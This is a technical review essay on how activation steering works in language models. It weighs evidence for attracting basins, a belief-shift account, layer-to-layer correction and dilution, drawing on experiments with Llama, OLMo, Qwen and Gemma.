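Finlayson and colleagues inserted sets of 128 synthetic activations into Llama at various layers and tracked their average norm growth through the later layers. The growth rates gradually approached those of natural activations. But norm-matched activations grew very fast at first, then their growth rate dropped to a low level before approaching the natural rate.

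The researchers also drew a new circle around the current activation at each layer from 13 to 28. In their example, a norm-matched activation moved into a norm-growth basin almost immediately. A shuffled activation started in a basin and eventually reached a bump, so its profile looked like that of a natural activation. They interpret both results as evidence that the layers jointly move synthetic activations to more natural regions.

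The profiles are stronger evidence than the growth rates because they compare a whole curve, whereas a growth rate is a single number that very different activations can share. Suppose a natural and a synthetic activation both have length 10, and the next layers add the same vector of length 30 to each, perpendicular to both. Both activations grow by a factor of 3.16, to length 31.6, so their growth rates match, but the difference between them is unchanged. They do point in more similar directions than before, which may make later layers treat them alike.

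The early growth of norm-matched activations suggests how this could happen. If a layer doubles an activation's length by adding a perpendicular vector, the added vector must be 1.73 times as long as the original activation. The sum then points 60 degrees away from the original activation and only 30 degrees away from the added vector. Most of the activation now comes from the model's own layer, so it's not surprising that it looks more natural than a random vector.

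That would fit the passive-dynamics hypothesis, since ordinary computation would have turned an unusual activation into one more like those the model normally produces. But the layers would be overwriting the activation rather than repairing it. A random vector has no original content to restore, so these experiments can't show whether the layers recover the right content or just replace it with something plausible. Replacement might be enough for fluency, but to stay on task, a steered model also has to preserve the original activation's information about the context.

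A stricter test would train a classifier on the full vectors at each layer to tell synthetic activations from natural ones. If even a good classifier did no better than chance, the case for convergence would be much stronger. Growth rates alone do not distinguish Gaussian activations created at Qwen's last layer from natural ones there, even though no earlier layer could have corrected them. So if growth rates also fail to distinguish synthetic activations that have passed through many layers, that is only weak evidence that those activations have become natural.

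### Speed barriers between activations

The other main measurement, speed through a single layer, was low around a natural activation and peaked roughly 90 degrees to either side. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that natural activations are more robust to perturbation than random vectors of the same length.

Staying short of these peaks doesn't guarantee fluent text, so they aren't a good guide to how far one can steer. Adding a perpendicular vector never turns an activation as far as 90 degrees, yet in Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments perplexity had risen sharply by about 44 degrees. The comparison is rough, because they turned every token's activation toward a meaningful concept, while the speed profiles use random directions. Speed can also rise well before its peak.

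Natural and synthetic activations also showed no significant difference in their single-layer speed profiles. A difference appeared only when the researchers drew a circle through two activations and ran it through several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 of Llama. Speed usually peaked between two natural activations, and the researchers call this peak a velocity barrier. Two Gaussian or two shuffled activations usually shared one low-speed region with no barrier inside it.

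To measure this, they took 128 new natural pairs. For each pair, they found the low point of each activation's basin and the height of the barrier between them. They counted the height as zero if both activations lay in the same basin. The table gives the AUROC for using this height to classify pairs as natural or synthetic.

| Compared with natural pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
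| Gaussian pairs | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Shuffled pairs | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

This is the paper's most consistent result on natural and synthetic activations. It holds in all three models and fits the finding from GPT-2 Large that sharp boundaries build up over many layers. It also extends the older plateau experiments by showing that matching the mean and covariance isn't enough to produce the boundaries.

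The two-dimensional maps give a similar impression. In OLMo, the researchers placed three random natural activations on a sphere and coloured each patch by how much layers 16 to 21 stretched it. The low-expansion basins were packed together in one hemisphere. Any three activations that don't lie in one plane through the origin fit in a hemisphere of such a sphere, so the informative result is that the basins don't spread over the rest of it. When the researchers projected the output surfaces onto a plane, spheres through two natural activations produced a shape with two lobes, while those through two synthetic activations produced only one lobe.

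A barrier on one circle doesn't prove that two basins are fully separate, because they may still be connected by a path that leaves the circle, and a space with thousands of dimensions has many possible paths. Wurgaft and colleagues found something similar for days of the week, where answers changed smoothly along a curved path but jumped along a straight one. Finlayson and colleagues themselves expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those of the same token in slightly different contexts, which may lie together on a low-dimensional surface.

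The synthetic pairs raise a more basic problem because they lie in low-speed regions too, so low speed can't be what makes an activation natural. They may share a region because each synthetic activation mixes weak traces of many unrelated features, and the feedforward layers respond to all such mixtures in much the same way. If the model writes coherent text from that region, the hypothesis gains support, since the model would stay coherent even from activations that have no counterpart in real text. If it doesn't, an attracting basin can lead to gibberish. Finlayson and colleagues don't report text generated from their synthetic activations, so their geometric results don't test the link between basins and coherence.

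### Is "attracting" the right word?

In dynamical systems, an attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby states approach over time. Finlayson and colleagues use a looser definition. They call a region attracting if the layers bring its points closer together relative to the surrounding regions. A simple rule shows how much weaker this is:

$$x \;\to\; 4x - \sin 2x .$$

Its slope is $4 - 2\cos 2x$, which is 2 at zero and 6 at about 1.57. A slope of 2 means that small deviations from zero double at every step, and no deviation returns to zero. A plot of the slope would still show a basin around zero with barriers on both sides.

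Even if neighbouring activations drew closer together in absolute terms, this wouldn't establish that they return to natural regions, because the whole group could still move to a place where no natural activation lies. To show attraction toward natural regions, one has to measure where the group ends up as well as how much it spreads.

Measurements of individual layers suggest that some perturbations shrink and others grow. Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, two of the models in the basin experiments. A layer's eigenvalues describe how it scales certain patterns of perturbation, and a pattern grows if its eigenvalue is larger than 1 in magnitude. They found growing patterns at every depth. In layers 5 to 19 of Llama, which include the layers of the barrier test, 17% to 30% of the patterns grew, so most shrank. About 98% of the eigenvalues came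 in pairs that combine scaling with rotation, so perturbations tend to spiral as they grow or shrink instead of moving in a straight line.

Eigenvalues can be misleading about what happens over a few layers, however. Take the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, so applying it often enough shrinks any vector toward zero. But applying it once turns the vector (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long. Matrices that can do this are called non-normal, and the Jacobians of trained models are strongly non-normal in the early layers. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normality from their linear description of Llama but kept all the eigenvalues, the effective number of directions that survive from the first layer to the last rose from 7 to 45.

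Llama therefore has a kind of funnel, but it narrows toward a few directions rather than a single point. A perturbation along one of those directions can persist or grow, so the funnel is no reason to expect later layers to undo it. The Jacobians also describe only tiny perturbations, whereas the synthetic activations in the basin experiments are far from any natural activation.

Mudarisov and colleagues looked for attractors more directly, in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. They reduced a layer's action on a single token to a simplified rule for how the token's direction changes, and searched for directions that the rule would leave almost unchanged. They then checked whether the rule moves nearby directions toward or away from each of these candidates. Of the 140 candidates, 8 were attractor-like (every small deviation shrinks), 16 were repeller-like (every small deviation grows), and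 116 were saddle-like (some deviations shrink and others grow).

This is evidence against picturing each basin as a bowl with a single resting point at the bottom. The feedforward layers don't seem to create such bowls, either. When the researchers left only attention in the rule, 15 of 100 candidates were attractor-like, compared with 8 of 140 for the full rule. This counts against the view that feedforward layers do most of the attracting, but doesn't rule it out.

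A resting point is labelled a saddle if even one deviation from it grows while hundreds of others shrink, so a saddle could still absorb nearly all random perturbations. Mudarisov and colleagues warn that their candidates are only approximate resting points, so the labels describe local behaviour and don't establish stability. They also used older and smaller models. Their result is compatible with the relative compression that Finlayson and colleagues measured, but it doesn't support the stronger meaning of "attracting."

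### What happens without the context

In some of the experiments, including the main norm-growth profiles, Finlayson and colleagues removed the context to isolate the feedforward layers, which produced the plateaus in *Activation plateaus*. They kept only the activation under study and the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that comes before the text, so attention could draw only on these two positions. They kept the marker because some models, particularly Llama, rely on attending to the first token. Without the marker, the remaining activation takes on the role of the first token and can become extremely long.

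Removing the context makes the experiment cleaner, but also less like steering. A natural activation from the middle of a document contains information about the preceding words, and the later layers would normally attend to those words again, but in this experiment almost none of them are available. Attention could help a steered model by bringing in intact information from the prompt, or harm it by bringing in steered activations from earlier tokens. An experiment without context measures neither effect. The norm-growth profiles looked similar when the context was restored, so that result probably doesn't depend on removing it, but this doesn't show what attention contributes when many positions are steered at once.

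Hahami and colleagues compared runs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with and without an added vector, which is a more direct test of recovery. Growth rates can't provide this kind of evidence because a synthetic activation has no unperturbed version to return to.

Hahami and colleagues also show why the context matters. They added a concept vector to one of ten sentences in a prompt and asked the model which sentence it was. With the vector added at layer 2, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a version with five sentences, they measured how the vector changed attention from the last token of the prompt. In the layer right after the addition, attention increased most toward the altered sentence in all 32 heads. Before the original difference faded, attention had passed information about it to other positions, where that information could still affect the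 answer.

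## If layers pull perturbed states back, why does steering change behaviour at all?

Finlayson and colleagues propose that the layers pull an activation deeper into whichever basin it is in, even if steering moved it there from another. A small push leaves the activation in its original basin, and later layers undo much of the change. A larger push moves it into a neighbouring basin, and the same layers then pull it deeper into that one.

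The toy model of plateaus, $x \to \tanh(2x)$, works this way. Repeatedly applying the rule takes a starting point of 0.2 to about 0.96. Lowering the starting point to 0.1 makes no lasting difference, but lowering it to −0.2 leads to −0.96, so a push of 0.4 causes a final change of 1.92. On this view, the layers erase weak steering and amplify strong steering, and the text stays fluent because the model also writes ordinary text from the new basin.

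### A refusal from a single push

Finlayson and colleagues tested this on refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Their steering vector was the mean difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests, at the token that ends the user's message. At every token of a response, they mapped how much the following layers stretch the space around the activation, with the refusal direction on one axis and a random direction on the other.

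When the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", its activations lay in a basin, and many of the maps showed a second, shallower basin in the refusal direction. When it refused to answer "How do I poison someone?", many maps showed a deep basin around the refusal's activations and a shallow one toward compliance. The researchers then asked about the sky again and steered only the first position of the response, moving its activation to the point on the refusal side where the layers' output moved most slowly as the activation turned. The model refused to answer, and its unsteered activations at later tokens also tended to lie in the refusal basin.

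One stronger push is enough to produce a refusal, which is notable because experimenters usually steer toward refusal weakly and at every position. But the effect could last without basins, because once the model has written the opening words of a refusal, the most natural continuation of that text is the rest of the refusal. One could check this by putting the same opening words into an unsteered response. If the maps look the same, the text is keeping the later activations in the refusal basin.

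For the first token, the only evidence is one benign question and one push that caused a refusal. Almost any theory of steering predicts that a strong enough push toward refusal will do this. The basin account predicts more specifically that a push ending just short of the basin's boundary should leave the answer nearly unchanged, while a slightly stronger one should turn it into a refusal. The refusal experiment doesn't include that comparison.

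### English, Chinese and Greek

Languages with different scripts are easier to study in bulk, because a single token usually shows which one the model is writing. Finlayson and colleagues averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations at layer 16 over Wikipedia articles, separately for English, Chinese and Greek, and used the differences between the averages as steering vectors. They then measured how much layers 16 to 19 stretch each part of the plane that contains the English-to-Chinese and English-to-Greek directions.

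In all six example maps from Finlayson and colleagues, two per language, the activation lay in a basin belonging to its own language. They chose the plane using the differences between the languages, so the languages were expected to occupy different parts of it. The main finding is the ridges of high expansion between those parts. The English basin is by far the largest, and the ridges form a T, as if one separates English from the other two languages and another separates Chinese from Greek. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy that privileges English, the main language of the training data.

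They also turned English activations toward Chinese in small steps, with the context removed, and recorded the most probable next token at each step. Activations in the first basin gave English tokens, and those in the second gave Chinese ones. This shows that the output changes at the boundary between basins, which the maps alone don't show.

### Setting the strength by the basin

If steering works by moving an activation into another basin, it can fail by stopping short of that basin or overshooting it. The right strength should then differ from token to token, and we should be able to find it from the speed profile. Finlayson and colleagues use this idea to set the strength for each token. They compute the speed along the steering direction and find the basin that holds the unsteered activation. They then choose the strength, up to a set maximum, that puts the activation at the deepest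 speed minimum on the Chinese side.

Sometimes the only other minimum lies in the opposite direction, which often means the model is already about to write Chinese. In that case, the method applies no steering. If there is no other minimum on either side, which happens less than 0.5% of the time, the method uses a fixed strength.

One strength can't suit every token, because the strength needed grows quickly with the angle. If an activation starts out perpendicular to the steering vector, reaching a minimum at 45 degrees requires an added vector as long as the activation. A minimum at 60 degrees requires one 1.7 times as long as the activation, and one at 80 degrees requires 5.7 times.

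The researchers compared their method with the plain difference between the two language averages, and with the same vector at a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. They also included an oracle, which picks the best strength for each test token using the test results, so no other choice of strength could do better. The two test sets were 10,000 held-out tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 tokens from FineWeb with Wikipedia pages excluded. The table shows how often the most probable next token was Chinese or non-Chinese; the rest were neutral tokens such as punctuation.

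| Strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, FineWeb | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.16% | 18.74% | 59.23% | 58.61% |
| Tuned, fixed | 11.18% | 8.18% | 68.07% | 74.81% |
| Set by basin | 10.55% | 6.61% | 69.10% | 77.94% |
| Oracle | 4.43% | 3.92% | 79.13% | 82.36% |

The basin method beat the tuned strength on both test sets by small but statistically significant margins. Per 10,000 tokens, it removed 63 non-Chinese tokens on Wikipedia and 157 on FineWeb, which is 9% and 37% of the improvement the oracle shows to be possible. The larger gain on FineWeb makes sense, since the fixed strength was tuned on Wikipedia while the basin method takes a new measurement at each token.

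Finlayson and colleagues' result shows that the speed profile contains useful information about how hard to push, but it does not establish their conclusion that basins play an active role in the model's computation. If the output switches from English to Chinese over a narrow range of angles, for whatever reason, speed will tend to be high at the switch and low on either side of it. Steering to the speed minimum then means steering well past the switch, which would work even if the layers corrected nothing.

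Part of the basin method's gain may also have nothing to do with basins. Steering with a fixed strength rotates activations with small norms further than those with large norms, and it steers every token. A fairer baseline would rotate each activation by the same tuned angle and skip the tokens that the basin method skips. If the basin method still did better, its remaining advantage would come from the location of the minimum.

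A more important limitation for the passive-dynamics hypothesis is that the test checks only the script of one token. A Chinese character counts as a success whether or not it makes sense in context, so the table doesn't show whether a steered model can write a coherent Chinese paragraph. One could test this by letting the model write at length with activations placed before, at and beyond the minimum, and having a judge grade the text.

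### Steering as a change of belief

A rival account explains steering without any basins. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the model as if it holds a degree of belief in a concept $c$, such as "I am a psychopathic character," against its opposite $c'$. (Wurgaft and Ekdeep Singh Lubana are authors of both this paper and the basin paper, so the rivalry is between ideas and not between camps.) By Bayes' rule, after a prompt $x$,

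$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')} .$$

The left side is the log odds of the concept. The right side contains the prior odds, which the model starts with, and the evidence in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues argue that examples in the prompt add evidence and that steering changes the prior odds.

The argument about steering assumes that the log odds depend linearly on the activation, as $w\cdot h + b$ for some fixed vector $w$. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activation then gives

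$$w\cdot(h+\alpha v) + b = (w\cdot h + b) + \alpha\,(w\cdot v).$$

The extra term does not depend on $h$, so steering shifts the log odds by the same amount for every prompt, just as a change in the prior would.

The same shift in log odds can change behaviour a lot or very little, depending on the starting probability. Adding 2 to the log odds raises a probability of 1% to 7%, one of 50% to 88%, and one of 99% to 99.9%. As steering strength rises, the probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve. A weak push seems to do nothing, and then the behaviour takes over quickly as the push gets stronger, even though the model has no boundary at which behaviour switches.

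Bigelow and colleagues tested this on questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", using five personas, among them psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 examples of answers in character, steered it at layer 12 and recorded the probability of the persona's answer. For $N$ examples and steering strength $\alpha$, their formula for the log odds is

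$$s\alpha + b + \gamma N^{k},$$

where $k$ is less than 1 because each further example adds less. For each persona they fitted these four constants ($s$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $k$) to 725 averages, covering 29 strengths and 25 numbers of examples. When they left some strengths out of the fit and predicted them, the predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98. The held-out strengths mostly lay between others that they had fitted, so this is a test of the curve's shape more than of its reach.

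The formula also gives the number of examples at which the persona takes over, which is where the log odds cross zero:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{s\alpha+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/k}.$$

Suppose $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $k=1/2$. An unsteered model then needs 36 examples to reach the crossover point. Steering that adds 3 to the log odds cuts that to 9, and steering that subtracts 3 raises it to 81. The predicted crossover points correlated with the measured ones at 0.97 in Llama and Gemma 2 9B, and at 0.91 in Qwen2.5 7B.

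The formula holds only over a limited range of steering strengths. The S-shaped trend lasted up to a strength of about 1.5 for the moral-nihilism personas and about 3 for the others. With much stronger steering, the probability of the persona's answer drifted back to 50%, even after many examples. The formula doesn't predict the strength at which this happens. In Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at all. Bigelow and colleagues measured only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No," and they chose behaviours that a capable model can already produce. They therefore assume fluent output and explain which behaviour the model selects.

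### Where the two accounts disagree

We can distinguish the two accounts by plotting log odds against steering strength. If steering shifts a belief, the log odds should rise in a straight line through the crossover. If steering moves an activation between basins, the log odds should stay nearly flat, jump at the boundary, and flatten out again. Plotting probability doesn't distinguish the accounts because both predict an S-shaped curve.

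The data of Bigelow and colleagues follow the straight line over the moderate range, which seems to favour belief. But each of their data points is an average over 100 prompts, and averaging can turn jumps into a smooth curve. Say every prompt switches abruptly at its own threshold, and the thresholds follow a logistic distribution with mean $\mu$ and spread $\tau$. The share of prompts that have switched at strength $\alpha$ is then

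$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha-\mu)/\tau}},$$

whose log odds are a perfectly straight line, although no single prompt changed gradually. Bigelow and colleagues mention that their formula fits averages better than raw data. Plotting the log odds for individual prompts would be a cheap way to find out which account is right.

The accounts also differ on what stronger steering should do. In the belief account, it keeps strengthening the belief until the linear range ends, while in the basin account, pushing past the bottom of the basin should eventually make the output worse. Traits that come in degrees, such as humour, fit the belief account more easily. To explain a slightly funnier response, the basin account would need a few more tokens to have crossed into the new basin, or many small basins along the way.

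The belief account's best result is the rate at which examples can substitute for steering, and the basin account has no equivalent. The belief account treats the two as interchangeable because both change the single quantity $w\cdot h$, and it allows the activations to differ in every other direction. It is therefore consistent with Mishra and colleagues' finding that adding examples to Llama's prompt moved its activations further from the steered ones.

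Steering success also has a predictor that doesn't involve basins. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that simple measures of how well two sets of activations separate correlate strongly with how well the resulting vector steers, even after controlling for layer and dataset. In an artificial setting with a known feature direction, better separation also went with a more accurate steering vector. This suggests that steering succeeds when clean data give a good estimate of the direction. Well-separated sets may also lie in separate basins, but basins would add to this explanation only if barrier height predicted success better than separation does.

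### One vector, four tasks

Hewitt's four-task vector is a problem for the simple version of the belief account. If the log odds of each task changed linearly with steering strength, a stronger push could only make a given task steadily more or less likely. It could not bring in one task and then replace it with another. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third task. Hewitt concludes that researchers shouldn't rely on the idea that a vector's direction represents a concept, that its length represents the concept's intensity, and that adding vectors combines their concepts.

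This could be consistent with basins if the arc along which steering turns the activation passes through four of them in turn. Four would be a lot for an arc that spans less than 90 degrees in the perpendicular case, and the refusal and language maps mostly show two basins along a steering direction. But Hewitt's vector was optimised to produce exactly this behaviour, so we should expect its path to be unusual.

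The result may not even require a nonlinear response to steering, provided the tasks compete. Let each task $i$ have a score that changes linearly with strength,

$$s_i(\alpha) = 5\,(2\alpha_i\alpha - \alpha_i^2),$$

and let a softmax turn the scores into probabilities. Subtracting $5\alpha^2$ from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged and turns each score into $-5(\alpha-\alpha_i)^2$. The winner is the task whose $\alpha_i$ is nearest to the strength used. With ordinary text at $\alpha_i=0$ and four tasks at 1, 2, 3 and 4, a strength of 2 gives the matching task a probability of about 99%. Every score is a straight line, yet each task wins only in its own range.

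Competition can produce the odd sum as well. In this made-up example, each vector adds a fixed amount to each score, and the highest score wins:

| Steering | Ordinary answer | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| $v_1$ | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| $v_2$ | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| $v_1+v_2$ | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

So the belief account could still hold if it were extended from a single concept and its opposite to several rival concepts, which Bigelow and colleagues leave to future work. But that extension wouldn't explain results for tasks that can appear together. One of Hewitt's tasks is negative sentiment, and a response can be negative while doing almost anything else, so something other than competition may be switching that task off. The layers are nonlinear enough to switch it off without basins.

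Plain nonlinearity is therefore the safer explanation for now, but it is so vague that almost any result would fit it. The basin account could be proved wrong, because it implies that the speed profile along Hewitt's vector has a minimum near each of the four strengths, with peaks in between. Such minima would also reveal a weakness in choosing strength by basin, because the deepest minimum along a direction could belong to the wrong task.

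A vector trained to behave this way may be too unnatural to tell us much about the mean-difference vectors used in both the basin and the belief experiments. Hewitt replies that averages of high-dimensional activations are odd too, and that trained vectors steer better with less loss of quality. That is a good reply to anyone who wants a general law about directions, but it doesn't show that the refusal or language vectors behave like the four-task vector. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be linear.

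### Abrupt switches in Gemma 3 27B

A post on the forum LessWrong, *there are walls in language models*, gives examples of abrupt switching in a larger model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. It is weak evidence because the study is exploratory, covers five pairs of prompts, and carries an automated rejection notice under the forum's rule against text written with language models. But the post prints the generated text at each step, so readers can judge the switches directly.

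The experimenters gave the model one prompt and replaced its activation at layer 40 with a blend of that prompt's activation and another's, raising the other's share from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. The model then wrote 30 tokens. With the prompt "The capital of France is" and a description of a cat as the other text, the model wrote the same list of European capitals, word for word, at every share up to 50%. At 60% it switched to French landmarks, and the text stayed identical from there to 100%. In another pair, the prompt asked for a story about a lighthouse keeper and the other activation came from the sentence about France. The model named the keeper Tiber at first, then Hemlock, and then Paris at 60%.

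The repeated wording suggests that the model always picked its most probable token, which alone can make a gradual change look abrupt. If the probability of one opening word falls from 51% to 49% and another word becomes more probable, the whole text changes. Next-token probabilities would show whether the underlying change was sudden.

The post also defines basins differently from Finlayson and colleagues, as clusters found among the activations of 207 prompts rather than regions that the layers compress. The switches don't match these clusters neatly either. Of the two control pairs drawn from a single cluster, one gave identical text throughout, but the other switched from European capitals to the Nile. The post argues that this second control stayed in the same mode, a list of facts, but that judgment was made after reading the output.

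To test whether the clusters attract activations, the experimenters started the model from blends at the switching points and recorded its layer-40 activation at each of the next 40 tokens. The distances to the cluster centres stayed roughly constant or grew, and the activations moved closer about half the time, as expected by chance. The post concludes that the basins are "geometric launchpads, not dynamical attractors."

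This result doesn't contradict the passive-dynamics hypothesis, which concerns what happens between layer 40 and the last layer within one forward pass. The experiment followed a single layer across many tokens, and each new token produces a new activation. Even runs that started at the centre of a cluster didn't tend to stay near it, so the measurement probably couldn't have detected attraction across either layers or tokens.

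## Which parts of the network could do the correcting?

In GPT-2 Large, activation plateaus disappear when the MLPs can't respond to a change, and Finlayson and colleagues also attribute most of the correction they observed to MLPs. But these results don't show what the MLPs do to a steering vector. They could write something that partly cancels it, or make up for the damage while leaving the vector in place. It is also possible that no component responds to the vector, and that it matters less only because the layers add their own output, making the vector a smaller share of the total.

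### Dilution

The simplest of these possibilities is dilution, which needs no correction. Natural activations generally get longer from layer to layer, while a steering vector added once keeps its length unless a later layer writes along its direction. The vector therefore makes up a shrinking share of the residual stream.

Suppose the later layers add exactly what they would have added without steering. The difference between the steered and unsteered activations is then $\alpha v$ at every later layer $k$, and its relative size is

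$$\rho_k = \frac{\alpha\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert h_k\rVert}.$$

Say the activation has length 10 at layer 16 of a 32-layer model, the steering vector is equally long and stays perpendicular to the unsteered activation, and the unsteered activation grows by 6% per layer. (The growth rate is made up.)

| Layer | Unsteered length | Length of the difference | Ratio | Angle between the two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
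| 16 | 10.0 | 10 | 1.00 | 45° |
| 20 | 12.6 | 10 | 0.79 | 38° |
| 24 | 15.9 | 10 | 0.63 | 32° |
| 28 | 20.1 | 10 | 0.50 | 26° |
| 32 | 25.4 | 10 | 0.39 | 21° |

More than half of the turn disappears, although no layer has removed any of the vector. Steering at an earlier layer leads to more dilution because more layers follow. At the same growth rate, a 45-degree turn at layer 4 would shrink to 11 degrees by the end, while one at layer 28 would shrink only to 38 degrees.

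Dilution can't be the full explanation, because it falsely assumes that later layers add what they would have added without steering. The first layer after the steering receives an activation turned by 45 degrees, so it will usually add something different. Dilution applies only to the steering vector itself, not to the changes the vector causes in later layers.

Dilution also can't produce plateaus. If the difference stays at $\alpha v$, a push twice as strong always leaves a difference twice as large. Pure dilution would give a straight line, with no flat stretch or jump, when an experimenter interpolates between two natural activations. Dilution doesn't explain why the difference along the added vector shrank in Hahami and colleagues' Llama experiment, either.

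### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

The most direct evidence that layers oppose earlier output comes from unsteered models processing ordinary text. Patrawala and colleagues ran about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through models from seven families and compared the contributions that different layers make to the residual stream. The cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, though it should be zero or positive if layers only built on earlier output. Layers further apart wrote in unrelated or similar directions.

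They call this pattern the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism. It appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. In the models that showed it, it appeared mostly in the first two thirds of the layers. The average cosine was as low as −0.4 in some pairs of layers.

A cosine of −0.2 is a modest reversal. If the two contributions are equally long, the second cancels 20% of the first, and the part that cancels makes up only 4% of the second's squared length. But −0.2 is far from what chance would produce. When Patrawala and colleagues paired the contributions of neighbouring layers from different tokens, the cosines averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033. On the same token, the cosines formed two clusters, one around −0.2 and a smaller one around +0.1, so the opposition is a distinct pattern rather than the tail of a broad distribution.

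Models learn this pattern during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training, had appeared in the middle layers by 21%, and kept getting stronger and spreading to more layers. So neither fine-tuning nor the architecture alone can be the cause.

Both MLP and attention sublayers do some of the correcting. MLP outputs oppose those of the preceding MLP and the preceding attention sublayer. Attention outputs oppose those of preceding MLPs but tend to align with those of earlier attention sublayers. Patrawala and colleagues conclude that the MLPs do most of the correcting, which fits the finding that plateaus depend on MLPs.

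### Does one layer respond to the other?

Two layers could oppose each other without any direct link, if both depended on something earlier in the network. To rule this out, Patrawala and colleagues changed how much of one layer's output the next layer received. For layer $\ell$ with contribution $c_\ell$, they gave layer $\ell+1$ the input

$$h_\ell + (1+\alpha)\,c_\ell ,$$

with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. At $\alpha=1$ the contribution is doubled, and at $\alpha=-1$ it is gone.

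Layer $\ell+1$ opposed the contribution more strongly when the contribution was larger. The relationship was close to linear in all the layers where the mechanism is active, so one layer's correction depends on the other's output. Removing the contribution completely often turned the cosine positive, especially in early layers, which means the next layer wrote some of what the missing contribution would have supplied.

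A response proportional to the perturbation always removes the same share of it. Like dilution, this can weaken steering but can't create a plateau. A plateau requires the layers to remove a larger share of small perturbations than of large ones.

The correction shows signs of a limit at higher strengths, generally starting to weaken above an $\alpha$ of about 2. Suppose a layer removes 80% of any push, but never more than 1.6 units. Doubling the push from 1 to 2 doubles the remainder from 0.2 to 0.4, but doubling it again to 4 leaves 2.4, six times as much. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this limit may be why some effective steering has required amplifying a feature to ten times its highest natural value. They didn't test this by steering a model, and a large multiple may be needed for other reasons, such as the feature being weak to begin with.

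### Which directions does a layer correct?

A layer could scale back everything its predecessor wrote, or it could remove some parts and keep others. Patrawala and colleagues used the layer's Jacobian $J$ to find out. If a small perturbation $\Delta$ enters the layer, the layer's contribution changes by about $J\Delta$, and this change opposes the perturbation when $\Delta\cdot J\Delta$ is negative. To find the directions in which that happens, they computed the eigenvectors $q_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the symmetric part of the Jacobian,

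$$\bar J = \tfrac12\,(J+J^\top), \qquad \Delta\cdot J\Delta = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot\Delta)^2 .$$

An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer cancels a perturbation's component along the corresponding eigenvector. An eigenvalue of 0 leaves the component unchanged, and an eigenvalue of 0.5 makes it 50% larger.

They then examined the eigenvalues for the 50 directions in which the previous layer's contribution was strongest. The eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5 in 50 cases where the layers opposed each other, and around 0 in 50 cases without opposition. So a correcting layer removes some of what the previous layer wrote and strengthens other parts. But the 50 directions hold only a little over 15% of the contribution's squared length, and the clusters may not describe the rest.

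Cancelling the component along one direction doesn't necessarily remove the perturbation. A two-dimensional example shows why:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer does not fully correct the perturbation, even though both eigenvalues of $\bar J$ are −1, which would suggest complete correction. Given a perturbation of (1, 0), the layer adds (−1, −2), leaving (0, −2). This removes the original component but leaves a perturbation twice as long in another direction. The symmetric part leaves out this kind of rotation, which is common in trained models.

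### Propose and reject

Patrawala and colleagues offer an explanation they call propose-and-reject. A layer writes several candidate features, and the next layer, whose attention brings in more context, removes the ones that don't fit. In the number 1,808,202, for example, one layer might write "hundred," "thousand" and "million" at the last group of digits, and the next might remove the wrong ones.

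The pattern across tokens fits this idea. In 79,000 tokens of text written by Llama, a line break had on average 12.4 pairs of strongly opposed neighbouring layers, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability." Numbers, dates and punctuation, whose roles depend heavily on context, generally had among the most opposed pairs. The beginning-of-sequence marker, which has no context before it, had none. The number of opposed pairs per token rose by about one with every additional 1,000 tokens of context.

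All of this evidence is indirect, and Patrawala and colleagues say they didn't test the hypothesis itself. Testing it would require identifying the features that a layer removes and showing that they were wrong for the context.

They considered whether normalisation could explain the pattern instead. It removes the length of the residual stream from the sublayers' input, so a layer might write too much and the next might remove the excess. But the pattern also appears in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which place their normalisation differently, and removing excess wouldn't explain why some directions get stronger.

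### Would it remove a steering vector?

Propose-and-reject is about a model's own output, whereas a steering vector comes from outside the model. The causal test doesn't cover steering vectors, because it only made a layer's existing contribution larger or smaller.

Still, a layer's input is a single sum of everything that earlier layers and the experimenter added, with nothing to mark where each part came from. The layer should therefore remove at least some of a steering vector that points in a direction it normally removes, and the same mechanism would amplify a vector that points in a direction it normally strengthens.

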